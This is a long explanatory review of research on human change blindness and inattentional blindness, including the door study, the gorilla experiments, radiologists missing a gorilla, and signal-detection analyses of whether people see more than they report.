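Visual short-term memory, which holds the earlier view for the comparison, keeps only a few items for a few seconds. A common way to measure its capacity is to show a display of N items briefly, remove it, and then ask whether one item is the same as before. Suppose that the observer remembers K of the N items. The chance that the tested item is among them is K/N, and the observer then answers correctly. Otherwise, the observer guesses "changed" with probability g. The hit rate H, the share of changed items that the observer reports as changed, and the false-alarm rate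 F, the share of unchanged items reported as changed, are then:

H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g

F = (1 − K/N)g

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the guesses and gives K = N(H − F).

For example, someone who sees eight items and has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a K of 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4. A person with the same memory who guesses "changed" twice as often would have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, and K would still be 4. If the whole display returns and any item may have changed, observers see no mismatch on unchanged trials and have to guess on all of them, so F equals g. The formula for this test is K = N(H − F)/(1 − F), and the original rates of 70% and 20% give a K of 5.

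Estimates of how many items people can monitor for change at once tend to be about four. Rensink and colleagues cite earlier experiments with brief arrays, in which people performed as though they were monitoring four or five randomly chosen items. In *The Attentional Capacity of Visual Search Under Flicker Conditions*, Rensink (1996) studied the question with a search task, using flickering arrays of rectangles in which one rectangle might change position. If the display changes every t seconds and an observer checks k items each time, each extra item should add about t/(2k) seconds to the average search, because people find the change on average halfway through the items.

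A limit of four items may not fully explain the long searches in the flicker experiments. At four items per alternation, 17 alternations would allow about 68 checks, probably more than the number of distinct objects in most of the photographs. Observers may have checked fewer items at a time or gone back to the same ones. Eye recordings by O'Regan and colleagues support the second possibility. In one typical record, a person actively searching for 48 seconds kept repeating much the same path and never looked directly at large areas of the picture.

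Researchers disagree about what K measures. On the fixed-slot view, memory has a small number of slots, and an item that doesn't occupy one is lost. On the shared-resource view, people can spread a limited resource over any number of items, but remember each less precisely as the number grows. The formula assumes people either remember an item or know nothing about it. If the shared-resource view is right, K depends on the size of the changes as well as on memory, because an imprecise memory is enough to detect a large change but not a small one.

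In *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, Wright, Pellaers and deKergommeaux (2024) had 44 students do a flicker task, searching among 16 lines for one that kept changing its orientation. The students found it in 2.68 seconds on average when it turned by 90° and in 2.94 seconds when it turned by 45°. The result shows that comparing two views is easier when they differ more. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a fixed number of slots could also hold imprecise memories.

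George and Flombaum (2026), in *Attention in crisis*, question whether a limited attentional capacity is needed to explain the flicker results. They used a pooling model like those in the research on metamers. Pooling hides some real changes outside the centre of gaze and also makes unchanged parts of the picture seem to differ, an effect they call "change noise". A measure that ignored this noise did not predict how long people took to find a change, but one that included it correlated strongly with search times. Search times for upright and upside-down versions of the pictures were also correlated, which suggests that the structure of the image matters more than its meaning.

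Their conference abstract gives no figures for the correlations. The model also needs an explanation for why naming an item speeds up the search. George and Flombaum suggest that attention selects a location and so reduces the noise from everywhere else, without any limit on the number of items. In both accounts, a local transient normally makes the search unnecessary.

### Pedestrians who appear while a driver looks away

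Most laboratory studies hide the change with an artificial interruption. Swan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, instead used a driver's ordinary glance to the other side of a junction. The simulator tracked the driver's gaze and, when the driver looked at a car approaching from one side, made a stationary pedestrian appear near the crossing on the other. The researchers counted a miss only if the location had been visible to the driver both before and after the pedestrian appeared.

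They tested 16 people with normal vision and 17 with homonymous visual field loss, in which a stroke or brain injury destroys vision in the same part of the visual field of both eyes. All the participants had practised and knew to press a button whenever a pedestrian suddenly appeared. Those with normal vision failed to respond to 6.3% of the pedestrians on average, with individual rates ranging from zero to 30%. Those with field loss failed to respond to 16.7% overall, 34.6% on their blind side and 10.4% on their sighted side.

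Swan and colleagues suggest that people with field loss have to rely more on memory for the side they cannot see. Another possible reason is lack of driving practice, since only three of the 17 people with field loss were current drivers, compared with 14 of the 16 with normal vision.

The miss rates for people with normal vision may underestimate the problem on real roads, where drivers have no reason to expect a pedestrian to appear at a particular junction. However, the test measured whether drivers noticed that somebody had just appeared, and a driver can see a pedestrian and brake without noticing that. Drivers with normal vision always looked at the pedestrian, and those with field loss did about 98% of the time. The pedestrians also stood still and posed no immediate danger, so the study does not show how often a missed change would lead to a collision.

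## The door study and changes to people one is looking at

In the flicker experiments, people found changes to the main items in a scene much sooner than changes to marginal ones. But experiments in which one person takes another's place suggest that people can miss a change even in something they are paying attention to. The best known is the door study, which the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998.

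Earlier experiments had used photographs, computer displays or films. Simons and Levin wanted to find out whether people miss changes only because they watch such material passively. They took their method from a television comedy show that had staged a similar event.

### The two experiments

An experimenter carrying a map asked pedestrians on the campus of Cornell University for directions to a nearby building. After 10 to 15 seconds of conversation, two other experimenters carried a door between him and the pedestrian, blocking the pedestrian's view for about a second. The first experimenter grabbed the back of the door and left with it, while the man who had been carrying that end stayed behind, took out an identical map and went on asking for directions. The two men wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 centimetres and had clearly different voices.

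When the pedestrian finished giving directions, the second man explained that he was running a psychology study and asked whether anything unusual had happened when the door passed. Most people mentioned only how rude the door carriers had been. If they did not mention the swap, he asked directly whether they had noticed that he was not the man who had first approached them.

Seven of the 15 pedestrians reported noticing the swap. The other eight had carried on the conversation and were surprised to learn of it. Some of those who noticed had also carried on, so the experimenters could not have told from behaviour alone who had seen the change. All seven who noticed were students of roughly the experimenters' age, about 20 to 30, while the eight who missed the swap were about 35 to 65.

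Simons and Levin suspected that social groups explained the difference. People tend to register what is distinctive about members of their own group, but see outsiders mainly as examples of a type. To test this, they repeated the experiment with the same two men dressed as construction workers, about 50 metres from a real construction site. One man wore a light blue shirt, a large tool belt and a hard hat with writing on it. The other wore a black shirt and a newer hat without writing, and had no tool belt. All 12 participants were students, the group that had always noticed the swap in the first experiment.

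This time only four students mentioned the swap when asked if they had noticed anything unusual. Another five missed it and were surprised to learn of it. The remaining three said they had noticed nothing unusual, then claimed to have noticed the swap when asked directly. None of them could accurately describe a difference between the men, so Simons and Levin concluded that all three had probably missed it. One woman who missed the swap explained that she had simply seen a construction worker and had not taken in anything about him as an individual.

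### What 27 pedestrians can show

With so few participants, the true share of people who would notice such a swap could be very different from the share in the sample. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Group | Noticed the swap | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, everyone | 7 of 15 | 47% | 25% to 70% |
| Experiment 1, students | 7 of 7 | 100% | 65% to 100% |
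| Experiment 1, older pedestrians | 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% to 32% |
| Experiment 2, students | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14% to 61% |
| Experiment 2, counting the three doubtful claims | 7 of 12 | 58% | 32% to 81% |

The study shows that people can fail to notice when someone they are talking to is replaced, since several participants did not notice. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, even on that campus.

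The evidence that clothing mattered is stronger than the sample size suggests. If students were equally likely to notice the swap in both experiments, a difference as large as seven out of seven against four out of twelve would occur less than once in a hundred times. Simons and Levin also made their prediction before running the second experiment, although they had found the age difference only after seeing the first one's results. However, they did not assign students at random to the two sets of clothes, and the outfits changed more than the men's apparent social group, since the hard hats probably hid much of their hair and gave them a conspicuous feature in common.

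Textbooks and later papers often make the result sound firmer than this. A caption in a Macmillan psychology textbook states that "most people" do not notice the switch. Attwood, Kennard and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Change Blindness in Real-World and On-Screen Viewing of Museum Artefacts*, write that more than half of the participants missed it. That is true of the first experiment, where eight people missed the swap and seven noticed it, but the majority would have reversed if one of those eight had noticed. Across both experiments, 16 of 27 people missed it, or 59%, with an interval of 41% to 75%. "About half" is a fairer summary. A textbook chapter published by the City University of New York gives that figure, though it misdates the study to 1988.

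### Politeness, the map and the likeness of the two men

Some pedestrians might have noticed the swap but felt it would be rude to mention it. Simons and Levin replied that social pressure seemed to push people toward saying they had noticed, because people who had reported nothing unusual sometimes claimed to have noticed the swap once the experimenter suggested it. A pedestrian who was only being polite would also have had to deny noticing when asked outright, and then pretend to be surprised.

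Another objection is that the pedestrians were attending to the map and hardly looked at the man holding it. Simons and Levin reported that most pedestrians made eye contact immediately before and after the door arrived, but this was an informal observation because the angle of their hidden camera ruled out a precise analysis. A person working out a route may also make eye contact but take in little of the face in front of them.

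The likeness of the two men is harder to assess. Nobody would be surprised if people missed a swap of identical twins in identical clothes. Simons and Levin therefore proposed four tests of whether a change is large enough to matter:

- People can easily put it into words, as with a blue shirt that becomes a black one.
- People can easily see the difference when both versions are side by side.
- It affects what the observer needs to do at that moment.
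- People who don't know the research expect to notice it.

They argued that their swap passed all four, but the third is doubtful. Someone giving directions has to know where the stranger wants to go but doesn't need to keep track of who is asking. They also said they would be surprised if people missed a swap between a very short woman of one race and a very tall man of another. Their result therefore applies to changes within a category, such as from one young man to another.

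### Swapped actors and later person changes

Simons and Levin had already tried the idea on film. In *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (Levin and Simons, 1997), viewers watched short films of an actor performing a simple action. In one film, an actor walked through an empty classroom and began to sit down, and after a cut to a closer view, a different actor completed the movement. The two actors were easy to tell apart and nobody else was on screen, yet only about a third of the 40 viewers reported the change. The 95% interval for that share, about 20% to 48%, overlaps heavily with the intervals for the door study, so we cannot tell from these two studies whether a swap is easier to notice when talking to someone than when watching them on a screen.

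People can also miss changes to the central object in a film. Simons (2000), in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness*, describes an earlier film of his in which a box replaced the central object, a soda bottle, while the camera briefly panned away from the table. None of the observers noticed.

Attwood and colleagues compared real and on-screen viewing using objects from the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford. One group of 31 people looked at 12 pairs of similar artefacts, such as Anglo-Saxon brooches, turning from one to the other after a second. Another 31 watched on a screen the view from cameras worn on the first group's heads. People failed to find a difference in 43% of the pairs when they saw the objects directly and in 47% on the screen, a gap that was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the viewing time to produce about 50% failures, so the overall failure rate means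 little. The participants were also told to look for differences in every pair, whereas the pedestrians at Cornell had no warning.

Levin and colleagues (2002) extended the door study in *Memory for centrally attended changing objects in an incidental real-world change detection paradigm* and found that people missed the replacement of a conversation partner in various situations. Emory University describes one version in which a person taking a photograph did not notice that the person being photographed had been replaced. This weakens the objection about the map, since taking someone's picture normally requires looking at them.

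In another version, by Simons and the psychologist Christopher Chabris, volunteers signed a consent form at a counter. The man who took the form ducked behind the counter, and a different man stood up and handed them a packet of information. According to Macmillan's *Visual Attention*, most participants did not notice the change.

*Perceptual load affects change blindness in a real-world interaction* (2018) reports an experiment with 103 participants, many more than the door study had. A researcher talked to each participant in a testing room, and another person took the researcher's place midway through. Thirty-nine per cent missed the change, with an interval of about 30% to 48%. This estimate is consistent with the door study's and more precise, although people in a laboratory may be more alert to oddities than pedestrians are.

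The experiment also varied perceptual load, the amount of information people had to process in the setting. Seventy-one per cent noticed the change under low load and 52% under high load. If the two groups were about equal in size, this difference of 19 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Load probably matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

### Never encoded, overwritten or never compared

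Simons and Levin concluded in 1998 that people do not form a detailed visual representation of the world. But people can miss a change even when they have stored the earlier view, and explanations of why people miss the swap in the door study differ on what they remember afterwards.

The pedestrian may never encode the first man's individual features, only something like "a man asking the way". Alternatively, the pedestrian may encode them, but the sight of the second man then overwrites the record. A third possibility, which Simons calls "first impressions", is that people encode the first view carefully and then take in little of the second. People may also keep a record of both views but never compare them.

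| Account | Memory of the first person | Memory of the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither person encoded in detail | Poor | Poor |
| First view overwritten | Poor | Good |
| First impression kept | Good | Poor |
| Both views kept but never compared | Good | Good |

Iconic memory, the brief trace of the whole image, would have faded during the second that the door blocked the view. Any detail that survived must have been in a more durable form of memory.

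Levin and colleagues tested memory with photographic line-ups after the swap. People who had noticed the change remembered both experimenters better than people who had missed it. The researchers concluded that those who missed the swap had relatively weak memories of the people they had seen, or could not access them. This fits the first account best, but noticing the swap may itself have improved memory by giving people a reason to think about both faces.

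In the film study *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects in motion pictures* (2003), by contrast, viewers who had missed a change still recognised the changed object better than chance in almost all conditions, and viewers who had noticed it were no more accurate. Some changes were much easier to notice than others, but this made no difference to how well the viewers who missed them recognised the objects. This suggests that weak memory was not the main reason viewers missed the changes.

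*Change Blindness: Theory and Consequences* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) cites an experiment in which people who missed a change recognised both the earlier and later objects at better than chance. Simons, Chabris and colleagues found that someone who had not noticed a basketball disappear might still be able to report its colour when asked in the right way.

People can also remember things they have looked at after their attention moves elsewhere. Hollingworth and Henderson (2002), in *Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes*, changed an object during a saccade after the viewer had attended to it and moved on. Viewers could detect the change whether the object was rotated or replaced by a different kind of object or another of the same kind. They also did well on later memory tests.

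A group that missed a change can still score above chance on a recognition test even if most of its members remember nothing useful. Suppose the test offers two photographs, and a share m of the participants remember the right one while the rest guess. The expected proportion of correct answers is then m + (1 − m)/2. A score of 60% would be clearly above chance in a large sample, but it implies that m is only 20%, so four in five participants could have been guessing.

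The evidence that people register changes without being aware of them is also mixed, according to Simons and Ambinder. Rensink reported in 2004 that some observers in flicker tasks sensed a change before they could say what it was, and proposed that they used a mechanism separate from ordinary change detection. Simons and Ambinder think a more mundane explanation is possible, such as observers waiting to check a change before they report it.

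The accounts may each be right for different situations. A pedestrian has no reason to check whether the stranger is still the same man, and may assume that people stay the same unless something suggests otherwise, so he or she may never compare the two men. In a flicker task, people are trying to compare the images, so limits on what they can hold in memory matter more.

Knowledge also affects what people encode. Simons and Ambinder cite research in which experts in American football detected meaningful changes to football scenes better than people unfamiliar with the game. Similarly, the student who saw only "a construction worker" may have missed the swap because she had encoded only the category, which fit both men.

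### Overconfidence about noticing changes

Simons and Levin described the door study to a class of 50 psychology students and asked for a show of hands from those who would notice the change. Every student claimed they would. A show of hands encourages people to agree with one another, so this poll is weak evidence by itself, but later research also found that people tend to expect to notice such changes.

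In 2000, Levin and colleagues reported that most people believe they would notice changes that observers very rarely detect. They called this error "change blindness blindness". In follow-up experiments, people still made the error when the question included videos of the change, so it isn't due only to difficulty imagining the change from a verbal description. The error also persisted when a long delay separated the two views.

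Simons and Ambinder suggest that people wrongly assume important events automatically draw attention. *Change blindness blindness*, a study of beliefs about change detection, found that people also wrongly predicted that looking for changes would make no difference. They missed more changes when they weren't looking for them, especially in complex scenes. Overlooking this difference would help explain why the psychology students were confident, since they knew about the swap when they imagined it.

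People do not always overestimate how many others will notice a change. In *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments About Others' Change Detection Abilities*, Ortega, Montañes and colleagues (2021) used two versions of a card trick in which the magician secretly changes all the cards. In the subtle version, the cards changed suit but kept their colours and values. In the obvious version, a mixture of red and black cards became all red. Sixty people who knew about the changes estimated how many others would notice them, and another 80 watched one of the versions without being told about the changes.

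| Change to the cards | Average prediction | Actually noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 41% | 22.5% |
| Obvious | 51% | 72.5% |

The predictors were right about which change was easier to notice, but they underestimated how much easier it was. The comparison is imperfect, because the two groups came from different universities and the predictors were on average 11 years older. People also seem to use their own experience as a guide to everyone else's. Among the people who watched without warning, those who noticed a change predicted that 57% of others would notice it, while those who missed it predicted 30%.

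These overestimates can influence how people assign blame. *Justice is (change) blind* describes four experiments on negligence, the legal failure to take reasonable care. Participants still overestimated how well people notice changes when asked what an observer should see or deserves blame for missing. A court that makes the same mistake could find a defendant negligent for missing something that most careful people would also have missed.

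## Unexpected objects missed during a demanding task

The pedestrians in the door study missed a swap that happened behind a door. In experiments on inattentional blindness, nothing hides the unexpected object, which often stays in view for several seconds. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1970s. They disagree about whether people who deny noticing the object didn't see it, or saw it poorly and were reluctant to say so.

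### Overlaid films and the cross task

In 1975, Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen used a half-silvered mirror to show two films in the same place, one of a hand-slapping game and one of people passing a basketball. Simons and Chabris (1999) describe the experiment in *Gorillas in our midst*. The 24 viewers pressed a button for each slap or pass in the game they had to follow, and they could easily ignore the other game. Later trials included four odd events. In one, the hand-slappers stopped to shake hands, and in another, the ball players threw the ball away and mimed passing it for 20 seconds. Only one viewer reported the handshake without prompting, and nobody reported the missing ball. Half the viewers gave no sign of having seen any of the four events.

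In a later film from Neisser's group, a woman with an open umbrella walked through a basketball game for about four seconds. Only six of 28 viewers who were doing a task as they watched reported her. Viewers without a task always noticed her, so she was easy to see.

The overlaid films looked strange, and the action was hard to control precisely. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock developed a simpler test, which they described in a 1998 book. People briefly saw a cross and judged which of its two arms was longer. On the fourth trial, an unexpected object appeared with the cross, and the experimenters then asked whether people had seen anything besides the cross. On a later trial, people ignored the cross and looked only for the object. The difference in how often people noticed the object on these two trials measures the effect of attention. Shin's comparison of open and narrow instructions applies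 similar logic to AI models.

About a quarter of people missed an object near the centre of gaze when the cross was at the centre. When the cross was off to one side and the object was at the centre, about three quarters missed it. Sharp central vision did not prevent this, perhaps because people suppress a location they are trying to ignore. Objects with a distinctive colour or motion, which usually stand out in a visual search, were no easier to notice. But people typically noticed a smiley face or their own name, though they tended to miss the name if one letter was changed.

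### The gorilla experiment

Many psychologists suspected that people missed the umbrella woman only because the overlaid films made her look transparent. To test this, Simons and Chabris filmed two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds. They made some versions by overlaying separate films, as Neisser had done, and others by filming everyone together, so that the people looked solid.

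Viewers counted one team's passes or, in a harder task, kept separate counts of its bounce and aerial passes. The analysis included 192 people, 12 for each combination of film and task. Overall, 46% missed the unexpected event (95% interval: 39% to 53%).

| Comparison | Noticed | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Solid or transparent film | Solid: 67% | Transparent: 42% |
| Easy or hard count | Easy: 64% | Hard: 45% |
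| Umbrella woman or gorilla | Umbrella woman: 65% | Gorilla: 44% |
| Gorilla, by team counted | Black team: 58% | White team: 27% |

The transparent films made the event harder to notice, but a third of those who watched the solid films still missed it. In the transparent films, the harder counting task reduced the share of viewers who noticed the event from 56% to 27%. In the solid films, the share fell only from 71% to 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

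"Half of people miss the gorilla" is a reasonable summary of the average, but the rate varied widely. All 12 people noticed the umbrella woman in one combination of conditions, while only one of 12 noticed the gorilla in each of two others. The scene in which the gorilla stops and thumps its chest comes from an extra test. Six of the 12 people in that test noticed the gorilla, which gives a confidence interval of 25% to 75%.

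Simons and Chabris excluded viewers who lost count, and among the rest, counting errors were only weakly associated with noticing the event, so those who noticed it had not simply stopped paying attention to the count. They also asked four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the viewer had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella. Only one person who said no to the first question said yes to a later one.

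### Attentional set

The gorilla was black, which may explain why people who were counting the black team's passes noticed it more often. A person's attentional set consists of the features or objects that a task makes them look for. Steven Most and colleagues tested its effect in 2001 by having people track black or white shapes on a screen and count how often the shapes bounced off the edges. During the task, an unexpected cross drifted across the display. The closer its brightness was to that of the tracked shapes, the more likely people were to notice it.

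Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. They found that 29% of people missed an unexpected object that matched the colour of the squares they were tracking, while 87% missed one that matched the squares they were ignoring.

However, these experiments used only black and white, so any object that matched one set differed from the other. They therefore do not show whether people notice objects because they resemble the attended items or miss them because they resemble the ignored ones. In another experiment by Nartker and colleagues, people tracked white squares, ignored black ones, and missed an orange or green object 29% of the time. They missed this object, which matched neither set, about as rarely as one that matched the attended squares. This suggests that resembling the ignored items matters a great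 deal, although bright colours may attract attention by themselves. Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, had to use duller colours in one experiment because over 90% of people in a pilot test noticed vivid ones.

An attentional set for ignoring white shirts makes it easier to count the black team's passes, but it also makes anything else white easier to miss.

### Exposure time, distance and individual ability

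People may be more likely to notice an object the longer it stays in view. In an early experiment with the umbrella woman, about a third of viewers noticed her if she crossed the whole screen, but only 7% did if the film stopped when she was halfway across. The two halves of her walk may have differed in other ways, though.

In an experiment with 756 people, Wood and Simons varied only how long an unexpected cross was visible. The share who noticed it was 41% at 1.5 seconds, 43% at 2.67 seconds and 49% at 5 seconds. If the chance of noticing were the same at every moment, 41% at 1.5 seconds would imply 1 − 0.59^(5/1.5), or about 83%, at 5 seconds.

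The researchers also asked people to mark where the cross was when they first noticed it. Of those who noticed it, 85% marked the side where it had appeared, compared with 53% of those who missed it. People therefore seem to notice an unexpected object soon after it appears or not at all. The researchers excluded 41% to 51% of recruits in each experiment, often for miscounting, so the results apply to people who did the task reasonably well.

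Speed seems to matter mainly because a slower object stays in view longer. Wood and Simons cite a study in which people noticed a slow object more often than a fast one, but about equally often when both were visible for the same time. The slow object also stayed close to the line people were monitoring, which may explain why the extra time helped in that study.

Distance from the focus of attention has a clearer effect. Kreitz, Furley and colleagues (2015), in *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, gave people a version of the cross task and a task in which they tracked moving letters. In the tracking task, 66% noticed an object that passed near the line they were monitoring, but only 37% noticed one farther away. In the cross task, the rates were 62% and 34%. People can also miss objects close to where they are attending, as when viewers missed the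 umbrella woman even though she walked through the same part of the screen as the players they were watching.

Kreitz and colleagues also tested whether some people are generally better at noticing unexpected objects. They measured working memory, how widely people could spread their attention, and how well they could ignore distractions, but these abilities predicted little about who noticed. In a study of 198 people, working memory was weakly correlated (0.26) with noticing a nearby object in the cross task and had no association with noticing in the tracking task.

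Among the 172 people whose results the researchers could compare across both tasks, those who noticed the object in one were barely more likely to notice it in the other (correlation 0.13, interval −0.02 to 0.27). Even this may be too high, because each person was in the same condition, near or far, for both tasks. Within each condition, the correlation was 0.08 or less. Missing the gorilla therefore does not necessarily mean that someone is unobservant. However, the participants were young students, and other studies have found that older people and people who have drunk alcohol notice less.

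### Radiologists who missed a gorilla

In 2013, the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested whether professional training helps people notice unexpected objects. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancerous, in CT scans. A CT scan is a series of images of thin slices through the body, and the radiologists scrolled through them as they would at work. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

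Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report seeing the gorilla. The researchers tracked their eyes and found that 12 of these 20 had looked directly at it. None of the 25 people without medical training noticed it either, though they also found far fewer nodules.

With only 24 radiologists, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 64% to 93%. The radiologists may have done slightly better than the untrained group, since four of them noticed the gorilla and no one without training did. If training made no difference, the chance that all four people who noticed would be radiologists is about 1 in 20.

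Expertise in finding nodules does not necessarily help people notice a gorilla, because it improves their attentional set for nodules. Radiologists learn to pick out small, round, light spots among blood vessels and to ignore almost everything else. The gorilla was large and dark, and the task gave them no reason to look for it. Expertise may help more when the unexpected object is relevant to what the expert knows. Kreitz and colleagues cite evidence that expert athletes notice unexpected objects more often than other people.

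A gorilla has no medical significance, but a radiologist looking for nodules may also overlook something important, such as a broken rib. In a related error, finding one abnormality makes radiologists more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, after an early explanation that people stop looking once they have found something.

Missing a second abnormality differs from missing a gorilla, because radiologists know that a scan may contain a second abnormality but don't expect a gorilla. The two errors may still share a cause. Finding one nodule could make radiologists attend more to nodules and less to other kinds of abnormality, so that they miss a second finding even if they keep looking.

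### Sensitivity and criterion

Most of these experiments rely on asking people whether they noticed anything. But people who suspect that they saw something may still say no because they doubt what they saw, worry that the experimenter will ask them to describe it, or fear that noticing it will suggest they neglected the task.

Signal detection theory separates how well people detect something from how willing they are to report it. It assumes that each person has some internal evidence that an object was present, and that the amount varies randomly. The amounts form a bell curve when no object appears, and a similar curve shifted towards higher values when one does. People report an object if their evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

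Here the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are the shares of people who say yes when there was an object and when there was none. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is zero if people cannot tell presence from absence. The criterion is zero if the threshold lies midway between the peaks, and positive if people tend to say no.

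Calculating the criterion requires trials in which nothing unexpected appears. Wood and Simons included some in one experiment, as a baseline for judging where people said they had first seen the cross. Nartker and colleagues used such trials to measure how readily people say yes, which to their knowledge no earlier study of inattentional blindness had done. In their fifth experiment, 71% of people who were shown an unexpected object said they had noticed something, as did 7.3% of those who were shown none. (Both figures include a small statistical correction.) Since z(0.71) = 0.553 and z(0.073) = −1.454:

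d′ = 0.553 + 1.454 ≈ 2.01

c = −½(0.553 − 1.454) ≈ 0.45

People were therefore good at detecting the object but biased toward saying no. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have missed it about 16% of the time instead of 29%, with a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

These figures do not prove that anybody held back, though. Suppose 69% of people saw the object clearly, and the rest saw nothing but said yes 7.3% of the time. The hit rate would still be 71% and c would still be 0.45, even though nobody who saw the object denied it. To find out whether people who say no have seen something, researchers need to ask them follow-up questions.

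### Evidence that people see more than they report

Nartker and colleagues did this in five online experiments with a total of about 25,000 people. The first was a version of the cross task in which a red line appeared on one side of the screen for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told everyone there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had noticed nothing, 68 (63.6%) chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

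The other experiments tested whether people who had denied noticing an object could identify its colour, shape or side. The fourth and fifth used moving objects that were visible for five seconds. The table shows the results for side in experiments 1 and 3, colour in experiment 2, and shape in experiments 4 and 5. For experiments 3 to 5, the figures in the third column are calculated from the corrected miss rates, which a reviewer of the paper worked out.

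| Experiment | Denied noticing | Of these, answered correctly | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 64% | 20.9% |
| 2 | 27.7% | 59% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 56% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 54% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 54% | 26.4% |

An earlier meta-analysis found that small samples and selective publication could explain previous evidence of this kind. Nartker and colleagues registered their plans in advance and tested far more people, so their results are much harder to dismiss. But the effects are small, especially with moving objects. In the fifth experiment, people who denied noticing the object chose the right shape about 54% of the time and the right colour about 52%, and they could not tell which side it had been on.

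The usual interpretation of inattentional blindness is that people who miss the object are not aware of it. Some theorists of consciousness cite this as evidence that awareness requires attention. Nartker and colleagues instead favour the view that inattention degrades awareness without abolishing it, and that people under-report what they saw. They hold this view more tentatively than their main finding, that some visual information remains available.

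### Objections and replies

Each person in an inattentional blindness experiment provides only one useful trial, because afterwards they know to expect something. Nartker and colleagues therefore combined everyone's answers and analysed them as if they came from a single observer, which they called a "super subject". One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published alongside the paper, argued that the combined data could hide differences between participants.

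In the first experiment, 39 of the people who denied noticing the line chose the wrong side. If they were guessing, about 39 others in this group should have guessed correctly, which leaves 29 who knew the answer. Counting these 29 as having noticed the line reduces the miss rate from 28.6% to 20.9%. On this account, the usual question misclassifies some people, but most of those who deny seeing the object did not see it.

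Nartker and colleagues replied that the calculation assumes people either see an object or do not. Suppose a person correctly picks which of two locations contains a faint pattern 70% of the time. This could mean that the person sees the pattern on 40% of trials and guesses on the rest. Signal detection theory instead holds that the person gets some evidence on every trial, but random noise sometimes outweighs it. If so, any division between people who saw the object and people who did not is arbitrary.

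Signal detection theory is well supported, but much of the evidence comes from people making many judgements about faint signals. The theory may describe a single judgement about an easily visible object less well. A score of 63.6% is equally consistent with a few people knowing the answer and with everyone having a slight clue, and one trial per person cannot show which is true. If some people knew and others did not, the difference probably reflects chance and circumstances more than fixed types of people, because noticing in one task only weakly predicted noticing in another.

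Other results fit the all-or-nothing account better. In one experiment by Wood and Simons, about 88% of people who reported noticing an unexpected object identified its shape, compared with 8% to 10% of those who did not notice it, which is no better than chance (11%). Nartker and colleagues argue that questions with so many options are too hard to reveal weak awareness, particularly in small samples.

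Confidence ratings seemed to offer a way to exclude people who were unsure. In the third experiment, 204 people said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing unusual, but as a group they located the line better than chance (d′ = 0.34, interval 0.08 to 0.60). The reviewer pointed out that 18 of them were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of these were right. The reviewer thought they had probably misunderstood the scale, and that the result would disappear without the 14.

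Nartker and colleagues replied that someone could be confident both that they had seen nothing and that, if there was something, it was on the left. They added that few people who had confidently reported noticing the line gave low ratings to their answer about its side, so few seemed to have misunderstood the scale. Removing only the people who were right would also bias the test towards chance. The reported d′ implies that roughly 120 of the 204 chose correctly. Excluding all 18 would leave about 106 correct out of 186, or 57%, which is borderline statistically significant. These 18 people are therefore weak evidence for either side.

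Another reviewer objected that many studies already ask several questions. Simons and Chabris did, for example, and nearly everyone who said no to the first question kept saying no. Nartker and colleagues respond that further yes-or-no questions have the same problem, and that people may be reluctant to contradict their earlier answers. Asking people to choose between two options that both assume the object was there avoids this.

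This reviewer also suggested that the correct answers could reflect unconscious processing, as when people who deny seeing a briefly flashed picture can still guess something about it. Nartker and colleagues argue that a deliberate judgement about an object's features is evidence of conscious perception unless there is good reason to think otherwise. This disagreement is partly philosophical, and more data of the same kind would not resolve it.

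People may instead see the object but forget it before they are asked about it, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe called inattentional amnesia. Simons and Chabris doubt this because people were no more likely to report the umbrella woman when the film stopped while she was still on screen. Some people could still report features of the object in answer to follow-up questions, so any forgetting cannot be complete.

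A weakness of the 2025 experiments is that they did not test how many people can see the object when they look for it without another task. Nartker and colleagues point out that their tasks are standard, and that people would be very unlikely to miss a bright orange shape visible for five seconds if they were looking for it. That is plausible for the moving objects, but less certain for a thin line that appeared for a fifth of a second near the edge of the display.

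The second reviewer also asked what it would mean for a radiologist to be aware of a gorilla in a scan but not report it. A faint impression that does not lead to a report or an action is of little use to the patient, but the cause still matters for preventing such errors. In their 2023 paper on ways of failing to see, Nartker and colleagues explain that if people require too much evidence before they respond, training or different incentives could lower their criterion. If inattention has degraded what they see, changing the display, the task or the way they search would be more useful.

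## Deliberate use of human blind spots

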